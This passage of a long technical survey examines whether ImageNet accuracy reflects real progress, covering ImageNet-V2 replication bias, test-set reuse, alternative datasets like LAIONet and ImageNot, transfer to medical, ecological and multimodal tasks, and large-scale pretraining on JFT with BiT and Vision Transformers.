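Another explanation for the slope is that a harder test spreads strong and weak networks further apart. Recht and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model in which every image has a difficulty, every network has a skill, and the chance of a correct answer rises along an S-shaped curve as skill increases relative to difficulty. If the new images are harder by the same amount for every network, AlexNet's fall from 56.5% to 44.0% implies that PNASNet should fall from 82.9% to about 73.7%, but it fell to 72.2%. The same calculation from VGG-19 predicts 72.7% for PNASNet. Later networks may therefore have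 gained about a point from adaptation, though sampling error could explain much of that, and the estimate depends on the simple model being accurate.

### How much of the drop came from the replication

Recht and colleagues built two other test sets from the same pool of Flickr images. One used only images that at least 70% of the workers had accepted, and average accuracy on it was 3.2 points below the original. The other used the ten most accepted images in each class, and average accuracy on it was 2.1 points above the original. On the version with matched frequencies, the average drop was 11.8 points. The average score therefore varies by 14 points across three sets of correctly labelled photographs from the same website, about as much as the scores of all the networks they tested since AlexNet differ from one another.

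Since small changes in selection matter so much, any mistake in the matching could produce a large drop in accuracy. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) reports one. Each image's selection frequency came from only about ten votes, so it was a noisy estimate of how readily people in general would accept the image. The validation images had already passed a filter and the Flickr candidates had not, so a candidate's high frequency was more likely to be due to chance.

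They compare this to matching coins. Suppose one pile contains trick coins that always land heads and the other contains fair coins. If someone tosses every fair coin ten times, about one in a thousand will land heads every time. Those coins have the same record as the trick coins, but about half of their future tosses will be tails. In the same way, some doubtful Flickr photographs were paired with clear validation photographs because ten lenient workers happened to accept them.

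Engstrom and colleagues collected 40 new votes for every ImageNet-V2 image and for a sample of the original ones. Workers accepted the original images 85.2% of the time and the new ones 80.7% of the time, whereas Recht and colleagues had measured a slightly higher rate for the new images. Reweighting the new images to match the original ones on the new votes cut the average accuracy drop from 11.7 points to 5.7. Correcting for the noise that remains even with 40 votes per image lowered the estimate to 3.6 points, plus or minus 1.5.

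They also tested the explanation on the votes that Recht and colleagues had collected. Repeating the matching with five votes per image instead of ten widened the drop from 12 points to 14, as expected if noise in the votes was causing the drop.

The remaining 3.6 points could come from tuning on the validation set or from other differences between the two sets of photographs, and Engstrom and colleagues could not tell how much came from each. Unless the new images are easier in some other way, a decade of tuning has therefore inflated scores by at most a few points.

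### People do not lose accuracy on the new images

Engstrom and colleagues' correction assumes that the new images are harder to recognise, but people who had practised the task did not find them harder. In *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* (Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues, 2020), five of the researchers learned the 1,000 classes by practising on 3,000 validation images and using a 400-page guide to the differences between similar classes. Each then classified 1,000 images from the original validation set and 1,000 from the three versions of ImageNet-V2, shuffled together. An answer counted as correct if it matched any valid label for the image.

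The five people scored between 0.9 points lower and 0.5 points higher on the new images than on the original ones. Under the same scoring rule, all the models lost about 5 to 8 points. ResNet-50, a common baseline network, fell from 84.2% to 75.7%, and the best model, which was pretrained on a billion Instagram images, fell from 95.5% to 89.6%.

High accuracy alone does not explain why the people's scores fell so little, since the weakest of them scored 91.9% on the original images, below the two best models, and still scored 91.1% on the new ones. Three of the five had seen the test images while labelling them months earlier, which could have helped them, but the two who had not seen them lost only 0.9 and 0.7 points. The main weakness is the sample of 1,000 images from each set, which gives every score a margin of error of one to two points.

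This result shows that networks have trouble with something about the new images that careful people handle well. It does not rule out an effect of tuning, because a network that had overfitted the original test set would also lose accuracy on new images where a person would not. To isolate the effect of tuning, researchers need a second test set drawn from exactly the same population as the first.

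### Contests with a hidden test set

Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning contests, routinely creates such pairs of test sets. Contestants submit answers for all the test examples, but during the contest they see only their scores on one part, the public set. Their scores on the rest, the private set, stay hidden until the end, so they can tune their models only to the public scores. Where Kaggle has split the examples at random, there is no distribution gap, and a model that does much better on the public set has probably overfitted it.

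Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, examined 120 Kaggle classification contests, each with at least 1,000 submissions, and found little or no sign of overfitting in most of them. The highest-scoring submissions showed somewhat more, but the effect was typically below 1 point of accuracy. The contests with large gaps between public and private scores usually had an obvious flaw. In one, the test data were brain recordings from seven people, and the organisers had split them by person instead of at random. In another, the public set had 400 examples and the private set only 100.

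These contests cover many kinds of data and model, so the finding is broader than one about ImageNet alone. But a contest lasts months, while researchers have worked on ImageNet for more than a decade. Even an effect of just under 1 point is larger than many of the differences between leading ImageNet models.

Fregonara and colleagues measured the effect of tuning on the test set by training 36,000 models on five small datasets, none of them ImageNet. For each of eight network designs per dataset, they tried 30 random combinations of training settings and chose the best one either by its score on separate validation data or by its score on the test set. They repeated this 30 times with fresh splits of the data. Choosing on the test set raised the reported accuracy by 0.08 to 0.18 points on CIFAR-10, a dataset of tiny photographs in ten classes. The gain disappeared when they scored the chosen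 networks on 2,000 new images. The increase was larger on the three language datasets, up to 2.8 points, partly because their test sets were much smaller.

The rankings barely changed when every design was tuned on the test set. Across the five datasets, only two pairs of designs swapped places, and the designs in each pair were too close to distinguish. When one design was tuned on the test set and its rivals were not, it overtook at least one better rival in 18 of 40 cases. To compare designs fairly, we therefore need to know how each score was obtained, because a team that doesn't tune on its test set will look worse than one that does.

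Trying thirty random settings only weakly resembles the tuning on ImageNet, where thousands of researchers read each other's results and built on the designs that scored best. Fregonara and colleagues acknowledge that searches that learn from earlier scores could overfit more. Their experiment shows that ordinary tuning does little harm to a ranking, but the evidence about a decade of accumulated tuning comes mainly from ImageNet-V2.

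### Why reuse has done so little harm

One explanation is that the models are alike. Mania and colleagues compared every pair among the 66 models that Recht and colleagues had tested. On average, the two models in a pair were both right or both wrong on 85% of the images. If the models had made their mistakes independently, this would have happened on 62%. All 66 models were right on 27.8% of the images, and all 66 were wrong on 4.7%.

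If two networks fail on nearly the same images, a test set that overstates the accuracy of one will overstate the other's by about as much. Testing the second network then adds little to the chance of a misleading score, and testing a thousand similar networks carries far less risk than testing a thousand independent ones. For models with 75.6% accuracy, the ordinary calculation, which ignores this similarity, guarantees that researchers can test about 257,000 models on ImageNet and have every score fall within 1 point of the model's true accuracy, with 95% probability. Taking the similarity into account raises that number about fourfold. It rises to about 100 million if every image is either easy for all the models or one on which they make independent mistakes.

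These figures assume that researchers choose the models in advance. In practice they do not, although Mania and colleagues also prove that similarity between models gives some protection when models depend on earlier scores. A guarantee that scores are accurate to within 1 point cannot establish that a lead of 0.2 points is real.

Mania and colleagues describe three other explanations, which could all be true. Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt showed that overfitting is much slower if researchers respond only to results that beat the previous best, as a field chasing records roughly does. Tijana Zrnic and Hardt obtained better guarantees against overfitting for researchers who make little use of old results. Vitaly Feldman and colleagues found that having many classes reduces overfitting. Learning that an answer is wrong reveals the right one in a two-class test but leaves 999 possibilities in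 a test with 1,000 classes, so each score reveals much less about the labels when there are many classes.

### Tests on different photographs and different classes

Even if researchers haven't overfitted the validation images, they may have spent ten years finding model designs that suit ImageNet's kind of photograph. ImageNet-V2 cannot test this because it copies ImageNet's source, classes and selection process. Two later datasets change some or all of these.

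Shirali and Hardt (2025), in *What Makes ImageNet Look Unlike LAION*, kept ImageNet's classes but changed how the images were chosen. They selected images by caption alone from LAION-400M, a public collection of 400 million captioned web images. A caption had to contain one of the names for the class and be close in meaning to its definition. After further filtering, their dataset, LAIONet, had 822,000 images covering 915 classes. Models trained on ImageNet scored 5 to 12 points lower on LAIONet than on ImageNet, and most of the highly accurate ones lost at least 10. Weighting classes by their frequency in LAIONet lowered accuracy by another 5 to 10 points.

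"What Makes ImageNet Look Unlike LAION" attributes models' lower accuracy on LAIONet to ImageNet's images being unusually alike within each class. The Mechanical Turk workers saw each photograph before accepting it and probably favoured typical views of the object. LAIONet's images were chosen by caption, which carries much less information about what a picture looks like, so more of the natural variety remains. In almost two thirds of the classes, LAIONet's images were significantly more varied than ImageNet's.

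They tested the explanation by requiring the image itself, as well as its caption, to match the class. As they made this requirement stricter, the selected images became more alike, until they were less varied than ImageNet's. ImageNet-V2 also fits the pattern. Its version with the lowest selection frequency is the most varied of the three, and most models lose about as much accuracy on it as on LAIONet.

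Nobody checked LAIONet's labels, and wrong labels would also lower the scores. Shirali and Hardt point out that CLIP, which did not learn from ImageNet's labels, had scores on ImageNet and LAIONet within 2 points of each other. But they had used CLIP's own text encoder to choose LAIONet's images, so this is weaker evidence that the labels are right than it seems.

Salaudeen and Hardt (2024), in *ImageNot*, changed the classes as well. ImageNot matches ImageNet's scale, with 1,000 classes of 1,000 images each, but it excludes every ImageNet class and uses others such as "cleats" and "batter". Software chose the images from a larger LAION collection by their captions, without human labelling. A network trained to tell ImageNet photographs from ImageNot ones was right 97% of the time.

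They then trained nine designs from scratch on ImageNot, from AlexNet in 2012 to ConvNeXt in 2022. They gave every design the same tuning budget, fixed in advance, because researchers who know which ranking to expect might keep adjusting a network until it lands in the right place. The nine designs finished in the same order as on ImageNet, and their improvements relative to AlexNet were nearly the same. When Salaudeen and Hardt divided each design's accuracy by AlexNet's, the ratios on the two datasets lay close to a line with a slope of 1.01 and a correlation of 0.99.

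The accuracies themselves ran from about 40% to 60% on ImageNot and from 57% to 85% on ImageNet. Much of the difference must come from ImageNot's noisy labels, so the lower scores don't mean the networks failed. But using 85% as a measure of how well the best network classifies images in general would have overestimated its accuracy on ImageNot by 25 points.

This is the strongest evidence that higher ImageNet scores reflected real improvements in network design, because the new scores used neither the old test images nor the old classes. It supports using ImageNet to compare architectures, but only when the differences are large enough to measure, because Salaudeen and Hardt note that similar designs have overlapping error bars. Every network in their comparison learned from the same images, so the result does not extend to gains from pretraining on other photographs.

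## Does a higher ImageNet score mean a better model for other tasks?

Salaudeen and Hardt could train every design from scratch because ImageNot has a million images. A hospital or wildlife survey usually has a few thousand labelled pictures, so it adapts a network that someone else trained on ImageNet. People commonly choose among the dozens available by their ImageNet accuracy.

### The evidence that better networks transfer better

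Kornblith and colleagues tested whether networks with higher ImageNet scores also do better on 12 other datasets, including photographs of food, pets, cars, aircraft, flowers, textures and scenes, with training sets of 2,040 to 75,750 images. They retrained 16 networks on ImageNet with identical settings, then tested each architecture on the new datasets using a linear probe on frozen features, fine-tuning, and training from scratch.

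"Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?" converted each accuracy p to log odds, log(p/(1 − p)), before averaging over the 12 datasets, because one extra point means more at 98% accuracy than at 50%. The correlation between ImageNet accuracy and this average was 0.99 for frozen features and 0.96 for fine-tuned networks, where 1 would be a perfect straight line. Fine-tuning the best networks also matched or beat the best published results on half of the datasets, without the methods that other researchers had designed for transfer.

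For networks trained from scratch, the correlation between ImageNet accuracy and accuracy on other tasks was only 0.55. It was 0.86 on the datasets with at least 10,000 training images and 0.29 on the smaller ones, so a better design seems to help by itself only when there are enough images to train it.

Kornblith and colleagues concluded that, broadly, researchers had not overfitted to ImageNet. However, the correlations of 0.99 and 0.96 describe an average over 12 datasets, which cancels much of the scatter in the individual datasets. The relationship on any single dataset is likely to be looser.

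### Higher scores from worse features

The correlation of 0.99 also depended on retraining the networks. When Kornblith and colleagues used the published versions instead, the correlation for frozen features was low and not statistically significant. They traced the problem to four choices in how some of the networks had been trained: label smoothing, which trains a network towards slightly uncertain answers; dropout, which switches off random features during training; an extra classifier attached partway through the network; and a missing scale parameter in the normalisation layers. These choices changed ImageNet accuracy by less than 1 point, but their effect on the other datasets was about as large as the gap between the best and worst of the 16 networks.

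Kornblith, Chen and colleagues (*Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?*, 2020) followed this up by comparing nine training objectives, the formulas that measure how wrong a network's answers are. They trained a ResNet-50 network eight times with each. The standard objective gave 77.0% on ImageNet and the best alternatives gave 77.9%, a gain much larger than the chance variation between runs. When the trained features were frozen and reused on eight other datasets, the standard objective gave the best results on most of them. Compared with the standard objective, cosine softmax, one of the two best alternatives on ImageNet, lowered accuracy from 60.3% to 36.7% on a dataset of car models and from 74.6% to 62.0% on a dataset of dishes.

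The better-scoring objectives separated the 1,000 classes more by making the features of images within each class more similar. This helps on ImageNet, where every sports car has the same label, but hurts when the next task is telling one make of sports car from another, because the features no longer capture the difference.

Fine-tuning removed most of the harm, since the objectives had changed only the last few layers, but the ImageNet gain still did not carry over to other tasks. Averaged over the eight datasets, the best alternative beat the standard objective by 0.2 points, which was not statistically significant. Many papers report ImageNet improvements of 0.9 points or less, and this experiment shows that a real improvement of that size can fail to improve results on other tasks.

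ImageNet pretraining also helped little on some fine-grained tasks, where the classes differ only in detail. In the 2018 study, fine-tuning beat training from scratch in 189 of 192 comparisons, but the benefit was tiny on cars and aircraft. The best network reached 89.0% on aircraft after fine-tuning and 88.8% from scratch. ImageNet has more photographs of cars than the car dataset does (12,455 compared with 8,144), but it sorts them into ten classes instead of 196, so a network can do well on it without learning to tell most car models apart. Pretraining still got networks close to their final accuracy about 17 times faster on average. Networks with higher ImageNet scores also did better on cars and aircraft, so the score helped to choose a design even where the pretrained weights added little.

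### Photographs taken for a purpose

All 12 of those datasets came from the web, mostly through searches on Flickr, Google and similar sites. For *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?* (2023), Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt instead chose six datasets collected to solve practical problems. They fine-tuned 19 networks on each dataset, from AlexNet (56.5% ImageNet accuracy) to EfficientNet B4 (83.4%), and searched widely for good training settings for every network.

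Across all 19 networks, those with higher ImageNet accuracy tended to do better on all six tasks. ImageNet accuracy explained between 34% and 74% of the variation, depending on the task. But most of this relationship came from the weakest networks, which did badly on ImageNet and all six tasks. It was much weaker among the 14 networks that scored above 70% on ImageNet. The table gives the correlation for those 14 and the scores of three of them. The tasks use different measures, all shown here on a scale from 0 to 100.

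| Task | VGG-16 (2014), 73.4% on ImageNet | EfficientNet B4 (2019), 83.4% | ConvNeXt-tiny (2022), 82.5% | Correlation with ImageNet above 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals in camera-trap photographs | 75.9 | 73.5 | 78.5 | 0.17 |
| Diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs | 92.9 | 92.1 | 93.0 | 0.06 |
| Proteins in microscope images | 67.9 | 69.5 | 69.9 | 0.26 |
| Melanoma in photographs of skin | 95.3 | 95.5 | 96.3 | 0.44 |
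| Disease in cassava leaves | 88.5 | 88.4 | 88.9 | 0.12 |
| Land use in satellite images | 98.9 | 98.7 | 99.1 | 0.05 |

EfficientNet B4 scores ten points higher than VGG-16 on ImageNet but does slightly worse on four of the six tasks. ConvNeXt-tiny beats VGG-16 on all six, so eight years of work did produce a better network for these tasks. But ConvNeXt-tiny also beats EfficientNet B4 on all six, despite its lower ImageNet score.

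A flat trend could also mean that the networks have reached the limit of what the task allows. That is probably true of the satellite images, where most networks score above 99%, but scores on the retinal photographs can still improve. Training on more heavily altered copies of the images (with changed colours and rotations, for example) raised the score there by about 3 points on the table's scale, while the 14 networks differ by less than 2. A version of CLIP that scores 85.4% on ImageNet also beat all 19 networks on all six tasks, although it used larger images and was pretrained on data from outside ImageNet.

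### Why the two studies disagree

The two studies disagree even though Kornblith worked on both. Fang and colleagues ruled out several explanations for the difference. Dataset size does not explain it, because the datasets in the two studies are of similar size. The number of classes does not explain it either, because CIFAR-10 has only ten and accuracy on it still follows ImageNet accuracy closely. They also reran CIFAR-10 with their own procedure and again found a strong correlation, so the cause is unlikely to be their use of published networks, which had been trained in many different ways.

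They attribute the difference to where the images came from. They conjecture that a large network trained on enough web images will do well on almost any dataset taken from the web, but that nothing guarantees this for other images. They measured each dataset's distance from ImageNet using Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the features a network computes on two sets of images. The six practical datasets scored between 152 and 231. Eleven of the 12 web datasets scored between 40 and 143, and the other, aircraft, scored 183. Aircraft and cars, where pretraining helped least, are the two web datasets furthest from ImageNet.

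Distance from ImageNet is only part of the explanation, however. The microscope images are the least like ImageNet, yet each extra point of ImageNet accuracy came with a gain of 0.29 points on them, the largest across the six tasks. Leaf photographs look much more like ImageNet, but the gain on them was 0.02 points.

Some of the weakening above 70% is a statistical effect known as restriction of range. Suppose each extra point on ImageNet adds 0.4 points on some task, and that unrelated differences between networks scatter the task scores with a standard deviation of 2.5 points. If the networks' ImageNet scores have a standard deviation of 8 points, ImageNet accounts for a spread of 0.4 × 8 = 3.2 points, and the correlation is

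3.2 / √(3.2² + 2.5²) = 0.79

Now keep only the better networks, whose ImageNet scores have a standard deviation of 4 points. ImageNet accounts for a spread of 1.6 points, and the correlation is

1.6 / √(1.6² + 2.5²) = 0.54

An extra point of ImageNet accuracy predicts the same average gain on other tasks as before. The correlation fell because the networks' ImageNet scores are closer together, while the scatter around the trend stayed the same.

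These figures are close to the camera-trap results. The camera-trap correlation is 0.79 for all 19 networks but only 0.17 for the 14 above 70%, well below the 0.54 expected from restriction of range alone. Restriction of range therefore accounts for less than half of the drop. Chance could account for the rest, because with a true correlation of 0.54, the correlation in a sample of 14 networks can easily fall anywhere from about 0 to 0.8. When Fang and colleagues added two newer networks, the camera-trap correlation rose to 0.43, and the other five correlations rose too.

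The slope is a better guide here because a narrower range does not shrink it. With the newer networks included, each extra ImageNet point corresponded to 0.28 points on camera traps and 0.39 on microscope images, but less than 0.1 on the other four tasks. So there is good evidence of a plateau on those four, but not much on the other two.

A narrow range of ImageNet scores cannot explain why the studies disagree, because the networks Kornblith and colleagues tested covered an even narrower range, from 71.6% to 80.8%. Their results still showed the trend because scores on web photographs scattered little around it, and averaging over 12 datasets helped.

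### X-rays and ecology

Pretrained networks are often used on medical images, which look very different from everyday photographs. In *CheXtransfer*, Ke, Ellsworth and colleagues (2021) trained 16 networks on CheXpert, a set of 224,316 chest X-rays from 65,240 patients. They measured how well each network detected conditions such as a collapsed lung or an enlarged heart, using AUC, the probability that a network ranks a random X-ray with the condition above a random one without it. The rank correlation between AUC and ImageNet accuracy was 0.06 with ImageNet pretraining and 0.08 without.

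The first figure is weaker evidence than it looks. All 16 pretrained networks scored between 0.853 and 0.866, with a margin of error of about 0.013 on each score, so there was hardly any ranking for ImageNet accuracy to predict. The result without pretraining is more informative, because those scores ranged from 0.814 to 0.866 and the gap between best and worst was statistically significant. Ke and colleagues also used one learning rate for every network, which may have lowered some networks' scores, whereas Fang and colleagues tuned the rate separately for each network.

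Several of the networks that did worst without pretraining were designed at least partly by neural architecture search, in which software tries many designs and keeps those that do well on ImageNet. Ke and colleagues suggest that the search had overfitted to ImageNet. This is plausible, but EfficientNet B2, a network of this kind, tied for the best score in the study when it was pretrained.

Pretraining on ImageNet still raised the AUC by about 0.016 on average, and by more for the small networks. A hospital would therefore have done well to start from ImageNet weights, but the ImageNet leaderboard would have been almost no help in choosing which network to use.

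*BioBench* (Stevens, 2025) tested 46 more recent pretrained networks on nine ecological tasks, including naming plants from dried specimens, recognising animal behaviour in drone video and telling individual beluga whales apart. Stevens froze each network's features and trained a simple classifier on them. ImageNet accuracy explained 34% of the variation in the networks' average scores on these tasks. The rank correlation was 0.55 overall and 0.42 among networks with ImageNet accuracy above 75%. Stevens estimates that, when two networks in this stronger group are compared, the one with the higher ImageNet accuracy does worse on the ecological tasks about 30% of the time.

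The evidence for a drop among networks above 75% is weak, because the 95% interval for that group, 0.15 to 0.65, includes the overall figure. Some of the mismatch comes from specialised networks. BioCLIP, trained on pictures of organisms, scores far below CLIP on ImageNet (58.5% against 83.9%) but almost as high on BioBench (34.3 against 36.7). Two of the nine tasks were so hard that none of the leading networks reached 10 points out of 100, so they add mostly noise to the ranking. ImageNet accuracy was still somewhat useful for finding a strong general-purpose network, as Google's SigLIP 2 came first on both benchmarks, but it was a poor way to compare a general-purpose network with a specialised one.

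### Tasks that depend on where things are

An ImageNet classifier assigns one label to a whole image, but many current uses of a vision network also require information about what is in each part of the image. Multimodal language models are an important example. In these models, a vision network called the encoder produces a set of features for each small patch of the image, and a small connecting network converts these features into a form the language model can process.

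In *Do VLMs Need Vision Transformers?* (March 2026), Kuo and Cascante-Bonilla tested 15 encoders in the same multimodal model on answering questions about pictures and locating an object from a description. All the encoders had been trained only on ImageNet, at the same image size. The researchers kept each encoder frozen and retrained the rest of the model in the same way each time.

Across the 15 encoders, the correlation between ImageNet accuracy and the overall score is only about 0.1. In the MaxViT family, higher ImageNet accuracy went with worse results on locating objects. The smallest version scored 83.4% on ImageNet and 15.8 on locating objects, while the largest scored 84.9% and 10.8. But in the MambaVision family, the larger and more accurate networks generally did better. The best encoders overall came from the VMamba family, whose smallest version scored 82.6% on ImageNet and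 39.2 on locating objects.

Kuo and Cascante-Bonilla found that some encoders did well in linear probes on other classification datasets but still made poor multimodal models. They had first suspected that the larger encoders had overfitted ImageNet, but they suggest instead that these networks specialise in classification itself, which is different from overfitting a test set. In their explanation, the networks keep the information needed to name the main object and lose most of the information about position.

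In their own experiments, one encoder taken from an object-detection system scored 13.1 on locating objects. When they added one layer to the connecting network and changed nothing else, it scored 44.6, so the encoder already contained the information. Some of the low scores among the 15 may also come from the connecting network rather than the encoder.

The clearest evidence that a network can improve at classification while getting worse at tasks that depend on position comes from a single network during training. *DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained a network with 7 billion parameters on unlabelled images and tested it repeatedly with linear probes along the way. Its ImageNet accuracy kept rising, but its segmentation accuracy peaked after about 200,000 training steps and then fell below its early level. The design and the data source stayed the same throughout,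 so neither can explain the divergence.

They traced it to the patches. Early in training, a patch's features resembled those of neighbouring patches on the same object. Later, they came to resemble the summary of the whole image, and unrelated patches started to look alike. To repair this, the team added a penalty for departing from the similarities between patches in an earlier copy of the network:

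penalty = ‖X_S X_Sᵀ − X_G X_Gᵀ‖²

Each row of X_S holds the features of one patch in the current network, and each row of X_G holds that patch's features in the earlier copy. Multiplying each matrix by its own transpose gives the similarity of every pair of patches. The features can therefore keep changing as long as these similarities stay the same.

With the penalty, the score on a standard segmentation test rose from 50.3 to 55.7, and error in estimating depth fell from 0.307 to 0.281. ImageNet accuracy went from 88.2% to 88.0%, so it gave no reason to prefer the repaired version.

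Segmentation and depth do not capture everything about local features either. *The Locality Trade-off in Masked Patch Self-Distillation* (2026) reports experiments with a variant of the penalty on two smaller networks. In the smaller of the two, the variant made it easier to match the same point between two views of a scene, but had mixed effects on how well the features recorded appearance. In the larger one, the features recorded appearance better, but matching did not consistently improve.

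Developers can speed up an image generator's training by making its internal features resemble those of a pretrained encoder. *What matters for Representation Alignment* (Singh, Leng and colleagues, 2025) tested 27 encoders for this purpose. ImageNet accuracy, measured with a linear probe on the patch features, had a correlation of only 0.26 with the quality of the generated images, though many had assumed that encoders with higher accuracy would work best. Measures of whether nearby patches have more similar features than distant ones had correlations of about 0.85 to 0.89.

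Mixing more of the whole-image summary into each patch raised ImageNet accuracy from 70.7% to 78.5% but made the generated images worse, with FID rising from 19.2 to 25.4 (lower is better). Only the amount of mixing changed, so this experiment gives much stronger evidence than the correlation does that information useful for classification can interfere with other uses.

### When the score is a good guide

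ImageNet accuracy is still a good way to choose a network for classifying ordinary web photographs, if the candidates were trained in similar ways and their scores differ by several points. It also helps rule out weak networks for almost any classification task, as the steep part of Fang and colleagues' trend shows. When the features are frozen, the training recipe matters as much as the score, but a bad recipe does much less harm if the user can fine-tune the network.

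Above roughly 70% to 75%, ImageNet accuracy is a poor guide to which network will do best on medical, microscope or satellite images, and a difference of a fraction of a point is not a good reason to choose one network over another. For segmentation, depth estimation, locating objects or guiding an image generator, users need to test the patch features, because the network with the higher ImageNet score may well be worse.

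The best alternative is a small set of tasks like the one at hand. For each of their six practical datasets, Fang and colleagues compared how well ImageNet accuracy and the average score on the other five datasets predicted the ranking of networks. For camera traps, the rank correlation was 0.58 with ImageNet and 0.93 with the average. For retinal photographs, it was 0.30 and 0.70. The average did worse only on satellite images, where the networks are nearly tied. None of the other five datasets contains camera-trap animals or retinas, so networks seem to differ in some general ability to handle such images that ImageNet accuracy does not measure.

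## What happened when models were pretrained on hundreds of millions of images?

In Fang and colleagues' study, the version of CLIP that beat all the ImageNet-pretrained networks had trained on hundreds of millions of captioned web images. Google had been running experiments on a similar scale since 2017 with its private JFT dataset, and much of what researchers know about very large pretraining sets comes from that work.

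### JFT and its successors

Sun, Shrivastava and colleagues (2017), in *Revisiting Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data in Deep Learning Era*, describe JFT-300M, a set of about 300 million images with 375 million labels from 18,291 classes. It was developed from the data behind Google's image search. An algorithm filters more than a billion image-label pairs, using signals from web pages, the links between them and user feedback to keep the pairs most likely to be right. About 20% of the labels it keeps are wrong. For example, it confuses tortoises with tortoise-shell glasses. Nobody knows how many correct labels are missing.

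JFT-300M's classes are very uneven in size, with more than 2 million images of flowers but 131 of train conductors, and about 2,000 classes have fewer than 20 images each. The classes also overlap heavily with ImageNet's. Sun and colleagues matched 941 JFT labels directly to ImageNet classes and collected 30 million JFT images with at least one of those labels, over 20 times the size of ImageNet's training set. A network pretrained on JFT has therefore already been trained on images from most of ImageNet's categories, though with noisier labels.

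Google later built JFT-3B, with nearly 3 billion images and about 30,000 classes, and then JFT-4B, with about 4 billion images. Outsiders cannot inspect any version of JFT, so they cannot check Google's estimate of the 20% error rate, repeat the experiments, or see how closely the images resemble those in a test set. Zhai, Kolesnikov and colleagues (2021) acknowledge this limitation of their JFT-3B study in *Scaling Vision Transformers*. They repeated part of the study on the public ImageNet-21k, with 1 million to 13 million images, and found similar trends.

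### The first large experiment

Sun and colleagues trained ResNet-101, a convolutional network with 101 layers, on JFT-300M. Four passes through the data took two months on 50 graphics processors. They then fine-tuned the network on several tasks and compared it with the same network pretrained on ImageNet.

JFT pretraining gave better results on every task. On COCO, a dataset of everyday scenes with a box around each object, average precision rose from 34.3 to 36.7. This score, from 0 to 100, measures how accurately a detector names objects and places boxes. On PASCAL VOC, an older detection dataset that requires less precise boxes, the score rose from 76.3 to 81.4. Segmentation and locating people's joints also improved by about 2 points each. On ImageNet, the network reached 79.2% accuracy with pretraining, compared with 77.5% when trained from scratch.

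To measure the effect of quantity, the researchers also pretrained on random subsets of 10, 30 and 100 million images. Detection scores rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of images N:

score ≈ a + b log N

Here a and b are constants for a given task and network. Every tenfold increase in data adds the same number of points, so going from 100 million images to a billion should help about as much as going from 10 million to 100 million. This is encouraging because the gains do not stop, but each equal gain requires ten times as much data as the last.

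The experiment does not fully separate the effect of more images from the effect of longer training. Sun and colleagues used the network for each subset after four passes through that subset, so the one for 10 million images had processed 40 million images, counting repeats, and the one for the full set 1.2 billion. Some of the rise could therefore come from longer training. In their ImageNet results, going from 12 passes to 150 raised the COCO score from 27.4 to 34.5 with no new images. Four passes through 30 million JFT images gave a lower score, 31.9.

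The number of classes mattered much less. Pretraining on 30 million images labelled with only the 941 ImageNet-like classes gave 31.2 on COCO, compared with 31.9 for 30 million images from all 18,000. Larger networks benefited more from JFT, which added about 1.9 points over ImageNet pretraining for a 50-layer network and 3 points for a 152-layer one. An earlier study found that detection stopped improving with 100 million Flickr photographs, and Sun and colleagues think its networks, AlexNet and VGG, were too small to show a benefit.

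### Big Transfer

Kolesnikov, Beyer and colleagues (2019), in *Big Transfer (BiT)*, compared three pretraining sets: ImageNet with 1.28 million images, ImageNet-21k with 14.2 million and JFT-300M. Their largest network had 152 layers, each four times the usual width, and 928 million parameters. They chose the settings for each new task with a fixed rule based on the number and size of its images, instead of searching for the best ones.

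ImageNet accuracy was 81.3% after pretraining on ImageNet, 85.4% after ImageNet-21k and 87.5% after JFT. On VTAB, a suite of 19 varied tasks with 1,000 training images each, including medical and satellite pictures, the scores were 66.9, 70.6 and 76.3. JFT beat ImageNet-21k by 2.1 points on ImageNet and 5.7 on VTAB, which suggests that the extra data helped most when the new task had few training images. With only ten ImageNet photographs per class, the network pretrained on JFT reached 76.8%, close to the 77.5% that Sun and colleagues got from ResNet-101 trained on all of ImageNet.

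The three datasets differ in their sources, classes and label quality as well as in size, so size alone does not explain these gains. Kolesnikov and colleagues also found that a standard ResNet-50 sometimes did worse after pretraining on JFT than on the smaller ImageNet-21k. Anyone who tested only that network might have concluded that more data did not help.

Short training could also hide the benefit of a larger dataset. A usual ImageNet run processes roughly 100 million images, counting repeats. When the researchers trained on ImageNet-21k for the same number of images, the network did worse on ImageNet than one trained on ImageNet alone. The larger dataset improved accuracy only when they trained three and ten times longer. On JFT, a network could seem to have stopped improving after eight weeks of processor time but show clear progress after eight months.

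### The Vision Transformer

Until 2020 nearly all leading image networks were convolutional. A convolutional network applies the same filters to small neighbourhoods of pixels across the whole picture, which builds in the assumptions that nearby pixels are related and that an object looks the same wherever it appears. Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image Is Worth 16x16 Words*, removed most of these assumptions. Their Vision Transformer (ViT) cuts an image into square patches, lets every patch exchange information with every other from the first layer, and has to learn from data which patches are related.

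The researchers pretrained ViTs of several sizes on the same three datasets as Kolesnikov and colleagues and fine-tuned them on ImageNet. In the model names, B, L and H stand for base, large and huge, and the number is the width of a patch in pixels, so a smaller number means a finer grid and more computation.

| Network | Parameters (millions) | Pretrained on ImageNet (%) | Pretrained on ImageNet-21k (%) | Pretrained on JFT-300M (%) |
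|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 86 | 73.4 | 81.3 | 80.7 |
| ViT-B/16 | 86 | 77.9 | 84.0 | 84.2 |
| ViT-L/32 | 307 | 71.2 | 81.0 | 84.4 |
| ViT-L/16 | 307 | 76.5 | 85.2 | 87.1 |
| ViT-H/14 | 632 | – | 85.1 | 88.0 |

When pretrained only on ImageNet, the large networks did worse than the base ones, even though Dosovitskiy and colleagues had tuned the settings that limit overfitting. The large networks did about 3 points better than the base ones after pretraining on JFT. ViT-L/16 had trained for twice as many passes through JFT as ViT-B/16, but it still led by 2.2 points when both trained for the same number of passes. The base networks gained almost nothing from pretraining on JFT instead of ImageNet-21k, and ViT-B/32 lost half a point.

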